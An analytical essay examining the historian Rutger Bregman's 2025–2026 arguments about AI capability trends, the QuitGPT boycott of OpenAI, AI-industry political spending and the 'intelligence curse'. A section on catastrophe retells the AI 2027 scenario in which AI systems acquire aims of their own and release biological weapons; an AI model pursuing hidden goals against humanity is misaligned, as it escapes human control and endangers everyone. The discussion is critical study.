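# Rutger Bregman on AI companies, Silicon Valley's leaders and AI risk

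## Who is Rutger Bregman, and why did he change his mind about AI?

Rutger Bregman (born 1988) is a Dutch historian who writes for a general audience. In *Utopia for Realists* (2014) he argued for a universal basic income and a fifteen-hour working week. In *Humankind* (2020) he argued that people are basically good, and in *Moral Ambition* (2025) that talented, driven people should work on the world's largest problems instead of pursuing status or pay. A clip of him scolding the very rich about tax at Davos in 2019 went viral, according to Prospect's *Rutger Bregman thinks our best days are ahead of us* (2024). In 2025 he delivered the BBC's Reith Lectures, a yearly series of radio talks by a prominent thinker. He also co-founded The School for Moral Ambition, a nonprofit that helps professionals change careers. His main essays on AI have appeared in the newsletter where he reports on that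 work.

Since 2025, Bregman has become one of the better-known people on the political left to argue that advanced AI is real, dangerous and likely to concentrate power. Much of his writing concerns a handful of frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. AI safety is the work of keeping advanced systems from causing serious harm through misuse or loss of human control. AI governance means the laws, institutions and agreements that decide how companies and states build and use AI. The two fields often meet, for example when a law requires a company to do safety work such as checking whether its chatbot will help someone make a pathogen.

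### From mockery to alarm

Bregman was at first dismissive of AI. Bregman (2026) recalls in *Yes, you should panic about AI* that for years he nodded along when critics called AI a con, and that in 2024 he laughed when ChatGPT could not count the r's in "strawberry". When he met young researchers who had devoted their careers to rogue AI, meaning systems that escape human control, he thought it a waste of talent. This was a harsh judgment from Bregman, who told Prospect in November 2024 that wasted talent was "one of the great tragedies of our time". At the time, the School's first fellows were preparing to take on the food and tobacco industries.

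He writes only that he changed his mind "at some point", but his public appearances narrow down the date. In November 2025 he gave the interview published as Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Can AI Lead Us to the Good Life?* (2025). In Otago Daily Times' *Tempering the power of the machine*, an article from the time of the Reith Lectures, he predicted mass resistance to an "AI arms race". In the last lecture, which the Canadian radio programme Ideas rebroadcast as *Why AI needs limits so humans can flourish* (2026), he warned Silicon Valley about risks to humanity's survival. He therefore went from laughing about AI risk to warning about it in under two years.

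Bregman then made his case in two essays. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, he accuses the left of "AI denial", meaning dismissing AI's abilities and dangers as hype. The essay appeared around June 2026, judging by its latest revenue figure for Anthropic, which is for May. "Yes, you should panic about AI" followed on 11 November, and a video version came out later that month. Foster (2026), in *Do we really need to panic about AI?*, reports that Bregman ends the video by asking viewers to call their representatives, protest, donate to AI safety groups and talk to people.

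In the November essay, Bregman presents his change of mind in an order that the dates contradict. He describes OpenAI's release of more than 700 mathematics papers, says none of it should have happened, and only then goes back to check what else the sceptics had predicted. But OpenAI released those papers in October 2026, after he had already pronounced the sceptics' central belief dead in the June essay. The apps and websites he had AI build for him also came too late to explain the Reith Lectures, since he describes them in June as the work of the past few months. Both essays are therefore better evidence of his current reasons than of how he changed his mind.

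### The climate analogy

The June essay opens in 2006, with Al Gore on a scissor lift following a rising carbon dioxide curve. Bregman argues that as the measured curve kept climbing, people who disliked what it implied kept changing their objections. They said the climate wasn't warming, then that humans weren't causing it, then that it wouldn't be that bad, and then that it was China's fault. He says AI now has a curve of its own, and its critics are retreating in the same way. They first called it autocomplete, then a mimic that would never reason, then a test-passer that no serious business used, and then a financial bubble. He concludes that AI denial is a disease of the left, as climate denial was of the right.

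His curve comes from METR, a nonprofit research group that measures what AI models can do. He says it tracks the size of the coding tasks an AI can complete on its own, measured by how long a skilled human would need: 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary listing, matches the last two figures, with about 5.9 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. METR first estimated 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, then corrected it.

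Bregman leaves out the reliability level. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon as the task length at which an AI agent should succeed a given share of the time, and the best-known figure uses 50%. "Twelve hours" therefore means that an agent should succeed about half the time on a software task that would take an expert twelve hours. The horizon at 80% reliability is much shorter. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, this horizon reached three hours in April 2026, which most forecasters had not expected before the end of the year.

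He also picks a fast doubling time, three months. METR (2026) found a doubling about every seven months over the whole period from 2019 to 2025. Bregman's own yearly figures grow eight- to tenfold, which is a little over three doublings a year, or one every four months or so. The philosopher Dan Williams, Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, puts the pace since 2024 at three to four months. The speed-up is real, then, and Bregman has rounded it in his own favour. (METR has not been taking this measurement "since 2019", as he writes. It released the data in March 2025 and reached back to older models.)

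It is less clear how far forecasts can rely on this curve. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) base their forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* partly on it, but concede that the method has "huge weaknesses". One is that nobody knows what task length would amount to fully automated coding. The newest models are also becoming too capable for the test to measure well. METR's own staff, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

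The analogy is weakest when it moves from the trend to its consequences. Well-tested physics shows that more carbon dioxide warms the planet, but METR's line measures success at software tasks, and no comparable theory predicts how much harm would follow if AI could complete longer ones.

The charge of moving the goalposts is fair only if the same people moved them. Bregman's targets include the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 2023 called these systems a "lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching", and Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, whose 2021 paper gave critics the phrase "stochastic parrots". He says they were all convinced that the project would hit a wall "any minute now". That describes Bender and Gebru's paper poorly, since it is mainly about the problems with ever larger models (energy use, biased data) and about fluent text produced without any grasp of meaning. Bregman accepts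 the concerns about energy and data. The point about meaning was not a forecast, and a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad doesn't settle it. The criticism fits Chomsky better, because he wrote as if there were things the machines could not do.

Bregman is more convincing about money. Sceptics emphasised an MIT study in which 95% of corporate AI pilots brought no measurable return. He replies that the 95% includes the 80% of companies that never ran a pilot, and that about a quarter of those that did deploy AI succeeded within six months. By his figures, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion in January 2025 to $45 billion in May 2026. He accepts that some AI companies may well be overvalued, but argues that the data centres and models would survive a crash, much as the tracks survived the railway bubbles.

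The left is less uniformly in denial than Bregman suggests. Dan Kagan-Kans makes a related complaint in "The left is missing out on AI", published in the newsletter Transformer. But by September 2026 The Nation, an old magazine of the American left, had published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), which calls for fear and aggressive regulation. Nolan, in *Minimum Standards for Taking AI Seriously*, accuses Anthropic of stealing his book to train its models, but treats his anger as separate from what people should reasonably fear.

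### The argument from track records

In November Bregman changed his approach. He argues that a layman who cannot judge the substance should go by the experts' track records. If one group says reasonable things but keeps being wrong, and another says things that sound insane but keeps being right, the layman should listen to the second. His example of the first group is Ed Zitron, and his example of the second is Daniel Kokotajlo.

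Zitron is a technology columnist who has argued since March 2024 that AI is a bubble, according to The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*. Bregman relies on a review by the engineer Dan Luu and reports that 25 of the 26 Zitron predictions in it failed. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu quotes Zitron calling Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024; Meta's revenue grew 22% in both 2024 and 2025. Zitron also thought Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so absurd that the chief executive should lose his job over it, but Gemini reached 750 million.

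Luu says he had ChatGPT list predictions without asking it to favour right or wrong ones, read or skimmed the posts behind them, and discarded those that no event could falsify. One of these was Zitron's claim that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, which came true but Luu considered close to a tautology. Luu thinks his post almost certainly contains errors. In a comment that Luu reprints, Zitron responds to his critics in general by saying that his work is thorough and that this annoys people whose work isn't, which doesn't defend his forecasts.

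Bregman relies on Luu's scoring for his second argument, but Luu has also said that METR's benchmark, the basis for the chart at the centre of Bregman's first argument, "isn't meaningful".

In 2021, when he had no job in the industry, Kokotajlo predicted that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and carry out tasks on their own, and that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots. Both predictions came true. He then led the team that wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Bregman says critics dismissed it as science fiction. Marcus's *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, the critique he links to, calls the opening claim of *AI 2027* "pure speculation" but allows that the scenario is conceivable.

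Bregman's most striking claim is that the world is now five months ahead of that scenario. For most of 2026 it was behind. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put progress on the measurable items at about 65% of the predicted pace in February, and later raised that to about 75%. The five-month figure comes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published the day before Bregman's essay. It refers only to how much AI is speeding up AI research. The size of the speed-up surprised the forecasters too. Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their model, the probability of a speed-up this large by November was under 4%.

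The figure also depends on a single investigation. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks going through company data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the earlier rate. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times when models from other labs are included. The share due to AI itself, which Bregman gives as "roughly 80 percent", was a tentative guess, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The assessment is still the best outside evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, but it covers one company and is weak support for a claim about the whole world.

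Two men may not represent two camps, and whether the people who say insane things "have been right" depends on which of them one counts. Luu calls Zitron the most widely cited AI sceptic he has seen, so the choice isn't arbitrary, but he also names a critic of AI whose reasoning he respects. He has checked the records of forecasters on the other side too. By his count, 7% of a set of predictions by the futurist Ray Kurzweil came true, while Kurzweil's fans cite 86%.

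Todd offers a broader test, which supports Bregman's conclusion more than his method. Scoring 18 months of forecasts, Todd found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Williams reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems, in November 2026. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews finds that even Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, two forecasters who took AI very seriously, guessed far too low on revenue.

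Most of the people who got it wrong, though, belonged to neither of Bregman's groups. The general public and superforecasters, who have a proven record of predicting world events, scored worst in Todd's review. Williams notes that in 2022 a panel of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI got one in July 2025. A layman who followed Bregman's rule in 2022 by trusting the people with the best general record would have been badly wrong. Company leaders, who have a clear interest in hype, were only a little too optimistic.

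### From capability to catastrophe

Kokotajlo's confirmed predictions concern what AI can do and how many people use it. Bregman retells the ending of AI 2027 in which an AI releases biological weapons in 2030 and kills most of humanity. For that to happen, AI systems must also acquire aims of their own, the lab that catches them must press on because China is close behind, and the attack must work. Kokotajlo's good record on chatbots and web agents is weak evidence for any of this. Bregman also leaves out that Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a second, more hopeful ending from roughly the same premises, in which AI progresses rapidly and humanity survives.

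METR also treats the two questions separately. On the day it published its estimate of the speed-up, it released its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In the review, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

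Asked why the world still feels normal, Bregman concedes that the sceptics have a point, and he credits the forecasters with being right about AI's capabilities. Todd likewise sees no large effect on GDP or employment so far, which is what he and most other forecasters had expected.

The sceptics who have kept up with the evidence now argue about the speed and scale of change. Williams, who leans towards their view, thinks that AI's self-improvement may be slower than the forecasters expect, and its effects on society more gradual. But he knows of no decisive argument against the forecasters, and he concludes that the chance that they are right should weigh heavily in collective decisions. This claim is more modest than the one in Bregman's title, and the track record is strong enough to support it.

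## Why does he attack OpenAI and praise Anthropic?

In a Guardian article of 4 March 2026, eight months before he told readers to panic about AI, Bregman supported QuitGPT, a campaign that asks people to give up ChatGPT. The Irish Examiner reprinted the article as *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*. His case against OpenAI there is political. He objects to donations by the company's president and to its work for the Trump administration, and barely mentions the dangers that fill his later essays. He admires Anthropic because it refused to do something the administration wanted and suffered for it.

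### The donation and the Pentagon dispute

Early in 2026 news broke that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Donald Trump. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections but may not give to candidates.) Bregman writes that this made Brockman Trump's largest donor of the last election cycle. The trade site Everything-PR, in *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), says only that he was the super PAC's largest donor in 2025. When Wired asked him to explain, Brockman said his donations served OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity. Bregman answers that staff at ICE, the immigration agency whose agents killed two people in Minneapolis in January, have used a ChatGPT-based tool to screen recruits.

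In late February, by Bregman's account, the Trump administration demanded unrestricted use of AI companies' technology, including for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, declared the company a "supply-chain risk to national security", a label the US normally keeps for Chinese firms such as Huawei. He also announced that anyone doing business with the military could no longer work with Anthropic. That night, Friday 27 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a deal to take Anthropic's place.

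Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled between February and May, according to figures Bregman himself gave in June, so he was wrong to call the punishment "essentially a corporate death sentence".

He also leaves out the terms of OpenAI's contract, so his readers can't tell whether Altman accepted the two uses that Anthropic had turned down. Anthropic's refusal was also narrower than "refusing to help build killer robots" implies. In December the company had agreed to let the government use its models for missile and cyber defence. According to press reports, the US military also used Claude in its strikes on Iran, and Anthropic bid for a Pentagon drone-swarm contest. This is consistent with the refusal, because Anthropic objected to particular uses and not to all military work. But readers who switched to Claude to keep their money away from the military would have been disappointed.

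Bregman was impressed that Anthropic took a risk. In VU Amsterdam's *The growing popularity of the Boycot ChatGPT campaign* (2026), published five days after his article, he rates Anthropic well above OpenAI. "They proved they had principles," he says of Anthropic, adding that its owner was prepared to stake his life's work on them. He presumably meant Dario Amodei, the chief executive, although Amodei shares ownership with many investors.

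### Narrow and easy

Bregman defends the QuitGPT boycott as a historian, arguing that the most effective consumer boycotts have been narrow and easy. QuitGPT has a single target, and cancelling takes ten seconds. He thinks #DeleteFacebook and the periodic calls to boycott Amazon failed because they asked too much. People who left Facebook lost their contacts, photos and groups. People who leave ChatGPT can switch to rivals that he considers just as good or better. He wants users of the free version to delete the app too, because their conversations "still feed the machine".

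He adds that OpenAI is financially vulnerable. He writes that it was on track to lose $14 billion in 2026, that its market share had dropped from 69% to 45% in a year, and that it had begun to run advertisements, which Altman once called a last resort. In a LinkedIn post from the same campaign, he wrote that it was spending three dollars for every dollar it earned. Investors watch its subscriber numbers "like hawks", he says, so they notice every cancellation.

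The argument depends heavily on those investors. OpenAI loses $14 billion a year, so subscriptions don't cover its costs, and losing some subscribers would add little to the deficit. Cancellations could do serious harm only by frightening the investors who cover that deficit. The market-share figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since a company in a fast-growing market can lose share while gaining customers. Free users cost money to serve, so their departure might even help OpenAI's finances, depending on what it earns from showing them advertisements.

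Frank van Harmelen, a professor of AI at VU Amsterdam, supports the campaign for another reason. He told the university that OpenAI cares about its image, just as Shell and the airline KLM do. On this view, a boycott can work even without hurting revenue if it embarrasses the company enough.

Bregman put the campaign's participants at 700,000 on LinkedIn and at more than a million in the Guardian. In June, Everything-PR gave the lower figure again, as the number of people who had pledged to cancel. A count of pledges shouldn't shrink, so the site was either using an old figure or counting something different. None of these totals should be read as lost subscriptions, because a pledge isn't a cancellation and many people who pledged may never have paid for ChatGPT.

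Bregman says he isn't against AI and writes that he uses it at work every day. He objects to the idea that people have no choice about which company they fund.

### Montgomery, Nestlé and Bud Light

His main example is Montgomery, Alabama, where Black residents stayed off the city's buses for 381 days from December 1955. Bregman writes that they broke the bus company financially and "broke the back of segregated transit across the American south". The boycott hurt the company, since most of its passengers had been Black. But the company did not make the segregation laws. In the spring of 1956 it tried to stop enforcing them, and the city went to a state court to force it to continue.

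Segregation on Montgomery's buses ended through a separate lawsuit, *Browder v. Gayle*, which four Black women brought in federal court. The court ruled in June 1956 that the segregation was unconstitutional, and the Supreme Court upheld the ruling in November. The boycott ended in December, once the order had reached the city. It had kept the community organised for a year, drawn national attention and made Martin Luther King Jr. a public figure. It had also persuaded the bus company, but not the city government, and segregated buses still ran elsewhere in the South.

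Bregman writes that "OpenAI is our bus company". If that comparison holds, he has chosen a target that doesn't make the rules. The demand for unrestricted AI came from the Pentagon, which had just replaced one supplier with another within a day, so a boycott that ruined OpenAI would leave that demand in place.

The Montgomery boycott also fits only half of Bregman's rule, because it was narrow but very hard. People walked to work for over a year, the authorities indicted dozens of the organisers, and someone bombed King's house. Yet in the same article Bregman denies that the great boycotts succeeded because millions of people "suddenly became heroic activists".

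The Nestlé boycott began in the United States in 1977 over the company's marketing of baby formula in poor countries. Campaigners called it off in 1984, after Nestlé agreed to follow a marketing code that the World Health Organization had adopted in 1981. They resumed it in 1988 because they thought the company was breaking its word. So even this success took seven years and needed an international code for the company to comply with.

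The Bud Light boycott is the best match. In 2023 conservative drinkers abandoned the beer after it ran a promotion with the transgender influencer Dylan Mulvaney. Sales fell by about a quarter, and Bud Light lost its place as the best-selling beer in America. Changing beers was as easy as Bregman says, but the drinkers wanted to punish a brand, not to change how anyone makes or regulates beer. Bregman has the larger aim of sending "a powerful signal to Silicon Valley".

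Three famous successes can't establish a rule about boycotts, especially when only one of them was both quick and easy. Many activists also believe that a single winnable target works best, but they have reasons to believe this whether or not it is true. Some sympathisers argued more modestly that a boycott is worth some effort if there is even a 5% chance that it damages OpenAI or pushes it to reform. That argument doesn't rely on Montgomery, but it holds only if damaging OpenAI is good on balance, which depends on where its customers go.

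### Who paid for Leading the Future?

Bregman also accuses OpenAI of helping to launch a $125 million super PAC "to make sure no state can regulate AI". The super PAC is Leading the Future, which is separate from MAGA Inc. When the group launched in August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that it planned to spend $100 million supporting AI-friendly candidates of both parties. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Bregman describes this aim fairly, but he exaggerates when he adds that the group wants "Trump, and only Trump" to write the rules, because Congress would normally have to pass them.

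The super PAC's money came mainly from four people. According to NOTUS, Brockman and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million in 2025, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) puts the group's total as of 31 March 2026 at $75.5 million. Those four gave $75 million of it, so OpenAI and Altman could have given at most $500,000 between them by then. The total is far below Bregman's figure of $125 million. Part of the difference may be promised money, since the group had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million.

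Bregman's article mentions neither Andreessen nor Horowitz, though together they gave twice as much as the Brockmans. This follows from his choice to urge consumers to cancel subscriptions, since consumers don't subscribe to investment firms.

Altman's part is less clear. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) lists him and OpenAI among donors who together gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors. But the list also includes Anthropic, which supports the opposing side, so the total isn't evidence that Altman paid for Leading the Future. In October 2026 he said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

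According to the filings, OpenAI did not substantially fund the super PAC, but its president, Greg Brockman, did. Brockman has said he gave the money in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, but he had also told Wired that his donations served OpenAI's mission, which makes them hard to separate from the company. Employees criticised the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. OpenAI replied in a blog post that no outside political group spoke for it. In the autumn, Rozen (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* that Brockman had signed Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement while the super PAC, Leading the Future, was spending millions to elect opponents of restrictions.

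The Brockmans never paid the second $25 million, which Leading the Future had expected in the first quarter of 2026. In June Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about how the group kept reflecting on OpenAI, and that he had no plans to give more. In July some OpenAI employees said they would pool over $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, which attributed his reversal to pressure from inside and outside the company. This is the closest thing to a victory that QuitGPT could claim, but it would have to share the credit with OpenAI's staff. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal Slack messages, gives them the leading role.

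The super PAC also did badly in the midterms. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent $250 million between them and won the safe races, but most of what they spent on competitive races went to candidates who lost. Leading the Future's largest bet on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that she lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

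Its one big success came earlier, in a June primary in New York, where it spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Bores lost even though a rival network, Public First, spent about $15 million to support him. The success was only partial because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

By October donors had lost interest in Leading the Future, which reported no new donations for the previous quarter (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). In March Bregman had portrayed the group as a lobby that attacked any politician who tried to pass safety laws. It did try to do this, but he overestimated what its money could achieve. Voters' anger probably did more to defeat it than cancelled subscriptions did. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, connects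 the results in key races with opposition to data centres.

### A rival in the same race

The main objection to the boycott is that a customer who switches from ChatGPT to Claude only moves money from one frontier lab to another. Even some supporters had similar doubts. In *Quit ChatGPT*, a thread on the Privacy Guides forum, one supporter recommends Bregman's video and article for their message about ChatGPT but twice declines to endorse the alternatives he suggests.

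Bregman's own later writing strengthens the objection. His November essay uses Anthropic as its main evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. He reports that the company's AI led 1% of its AI research tasks in March and 26% by August. He had also asked readers in March to drop OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. If a lab that automates its own research is heading for the catastrophe he describes, more revenue for Anthropic could bring that catastrophe closer. OpenAI's collapse would not delay it much either, if he is right that the technology would survive a crash.

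Bregman comes close to a good reply but doesn't spell it out. The boycott was about how companies behave towards a government, which can matter whether or not the boycott slows AI down. Anthropic lost its federal customers for refusing a government demand. If it had gained nothing elsewhere, the next company to face such a demand would have had a strong commercial reason to give in. Users could make refusal less expensive by moving their subscriptions. This seems a better justification for the boycott than the argument from OpenAI's losses, because it doesn't depend on OpenAI failing.

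Rewarding Anthropic does require users to keep watching it. Anthropic also spends money on politics, and is a significant backer of Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Bregman wants those too, so he has less reason to complain about the group's aims. But part of his charge against OpenAI was that an AI company was using its wealth to influence who writes the rules, and on the evidence of 2026, that describes Anthropic at least as well.

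### "Conscience is not a policy"

By June Bregman had a second example of restraint at Anthropic. The company had built Mythos, a model that could find and exploit critical flaws in the systems behind power grids and water supplies. It decided not to release the model to the public and instead gave access to a small group of cyber-defenders, to give them a head start. Bregman stresses that no regulator or law forced Anthropic to do this, even though it had billions of dollars to earn. He writes that he is glad such a conscience exists, but that "conscience is not a policy."

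In the same passage, Bregman mentions that Britain's AI Security Institute had found similar abilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This supports his point more strongly than his own argument does, because it means Anthropic's decision could not keep those abilities out of the world. One company's scruples don't bind its competitors, and the company itself may abandon them after a change of management or a bad quarter.

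The remark adds to what he said in March. He still thought Anthropic had behaved well, but he expected good behaviour to achieve less. In March he offered consumers a choice between a company with principles and one without. In the June essay he mentions OpenAI's vulnerability only in passing, as a financial matter, and doesn't ask anyone to cancel anything. He now wanted governments to evaluate the models and set safety standards for all the companies, because he had come to see the concentration of power in a few private hands as the deepest risk.

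In November, Bregman used Anthropic as the example where the acceleration that frightens him is easiest to measure. This doesn't retract his praise, since a company can have principles and still be building something dangerous. According to Foster, his requests to viewers at the end of his November video did not include a boycott.

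## What does he fear AI will do to democracy, and what does he want done?

Bregman gave the last of his four Reith Lectures at Stanford's business school on 11 November 2025, in Silicon Valley, where the industry he was criticising is based. According to *Rutger Bregman on Fighting For Humanity In the Age of the Machine*, by Stanford's Corporations and Society Initiative, he built the lecture around five questions that religions try to answer. On the question of where humanity is going, he warned that AI might become a new "mistake in the history of the human race", echoing Jared Diamond's description of farming.

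Most of his evidence comes from social media. In the Otago Daily Times extract, he says American teenagers spend 70% less time hosting or attending parties than in 2003, and he blames Silicon Valley. He expects AI companions to make this worse, because companies will compete for people's affection as well as their attention. He mentions machines that nobody can control but spends more time on loneliness and addiction.

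### The dragon

Bregman draws a parallel with the temperance movement, the nineteenth-century campaign against alcohol. The drinks trade then faced no age restrictions, warning labels or limits on advertising. Women and workers led a movement that demanded higher taxes, stricter licensing and eventually prohibition. Bregman sees the technology companies as a new addiction industry, and he told them "you're awakening a dragon". He thought a small group of citizens could start a mass movement against the AI race, like the protests Bertrand Russell led against nuclear weapons. He was partly threatening the companies, since those that resist moderate rules may end up with drastic ones.

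The parallel with temperance fits compulsive chatbot use better than it fits the building of ever more powerful models, which consumers can't give up because they aren't the ones doing it. Temperance was also slow. Campaigners founded the American Temperance Society in 1826, but Prohibition didn't begin until 1920, and the country repealed it in 1933. Bregman wrote in June 2026 that the next five to ten years could be among the wildest in history, which leaves little time for such a slow movement.

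He said in the lecture that people in the West wanted more regulation by three to one, and US polling points the same way. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, held that view, while only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. The poll was about speed rather than regulation, so it doesn't confirm his ratio. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, finds large majorities for caution in the US, Europe and Australia, but says the issue isn't yet extremely important to them.

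Where people have organised, they have mostly opposed data centres. In February 2026 the mayor of Denver announced a moratorium on them. Senator Bernie Sanders, in *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, noted with satisfaction that people had dismissed the idea as "Luddite" only months before. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by March dozens of cities and counties and about a dozen states were considering pauses, and that both Democrats and Republicans were leading the efforts. Many of these campaigners worry about water, land and electricity bills as much as about AI, but their campaigns are the closest thing so far to the resistance Bregman predicted. By June, however, he was calling for "no more NIMBY-ism" and faster permits for data centres.

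### From pathogens to power

In the June essay, Bregman's list of dangers starts with biological weapons. An AI company had hired David Relman, a biosecurity expert at Stanford, to test a chatbot before its release. The chatbot's advice about an attack shook him so badly that he took a walk to clear his head. Bregman also cites a study in which ChatGPT outperformed 94% of PhD virologists on laboratory questions in their field. He recalls the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had money and trained scientists but never obtained Ebola, and he thinks a chatbot would now help such a group. But the cult's failure also suggests that practical skill matters as much as knowledge, and a test of written answers can't measure how much of that skill a chatbot supplies.

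He discusses cyberattacks more briefly, citing models that could break into power grids and water systems. He says "the deepest risk of all" is that a few people could own machines that let them do without everyone else, which could happen without a terrorist or a malfunction.

Bregman's argument begins with tax. Rulers needed soldiers, and money for wars and roads. They could get these only from their subjects, who demanded a voice in return. He calls this the fiscal bargain and sums it up by reversing the old slogan to "no representation without taxation." He thinks this bargain did more to create democracy than the ideas of any founding father.

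Oil weakens the bargain because a government funded by oil needs little from its citizens, so it has less reason to educate them or listen to them. Political scientists call this the resource curse. Bregman names Saudi Arabia, Venezuela and Russia as examples, and says Norway and Alaska managed their oil well.

AI could have the same effect in countries without oil. If machines write the code, drive the trucks and fight the wars, their owners no longer need other people as workers, soldiers or taxpayers. Bregman says the bargain weakens even if AI replaces only "a meaningful fraction" of what people do.

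He credits this idea to Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who set it out in a series of essays, *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power through votes or revolt. AI that replaces labour removes the financial reason. They expect it to be worse than oil, because oil runs out and still takes some people to manage.

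They also suggest that the curse would be taking hold if rich countries came to depend on AI companies for revenue as much as Norway and Saudi Arabia depend on oil. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's state revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Bregman instead points to the fortunes of the richest Americans. The top 0.00001% of US households, about thirteen of them, own wealth equal to 12% of national income, up from 4% for the same share of households in 1910. This is a striking rise, but it doesn't show that governments have stopped needing ordinary taxpayers.

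### Does oil really do this?

Researchers still argue about the resource curse. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over many decades and found that oil and minerals did not make them less democratic in the long run. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that the harm shows up after the 1970s, when governments took over profits that foreign companies used to keep. If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who collects the money. AI's profits go to private companies, so governments would still need to collect taxes. They might come to depend on a handful of firms instead of millions of workers, which would give those firms a lot of influence.

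Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This helps explain why Norway stayed democratic, since it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had honest officials. The finding is mildly reassuring for other established democracies, though Bregman would probably not be reassured about the United States, whose government he calls "increasingly fascist".

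Alaska fits his argument less well. The state abolished its personal income tax in 1980 and has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. Alaskans have kept their representation while paying the state very little tax, though Alaska is limited evidence about whole countries because it is part of a larger democracy.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison. Both had about $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had its own autocrat, in power since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog, the political scientists who made the comparison, argue that oil-rich autocrats build welfare states when they fear a revolt. So a ruler who doesn't need people's taxes may still look after them, although Oman built clinics without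 becoming a democracy. Drago and Laine reply that rulers can take back what they gave under threat, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones would make revolt much harder.

Bregman's history of democracy is also too simple. Rulers who needed labour often took it by force, as slavery and serfdom show, and women paid taxes long before they could vote. Pensioners do little paid work and no fighting, yet politicians in rich democracies are careful not to upset them, because pensioners vote. In June Bregman calls rulers' need for people "the foundation of every right we have", but in the lecture, according to Ideas, "small groups of committed citizens" bend history towards justice. If organised citizens won those rights, they might be able to defend them even after machines had taken their jobs.

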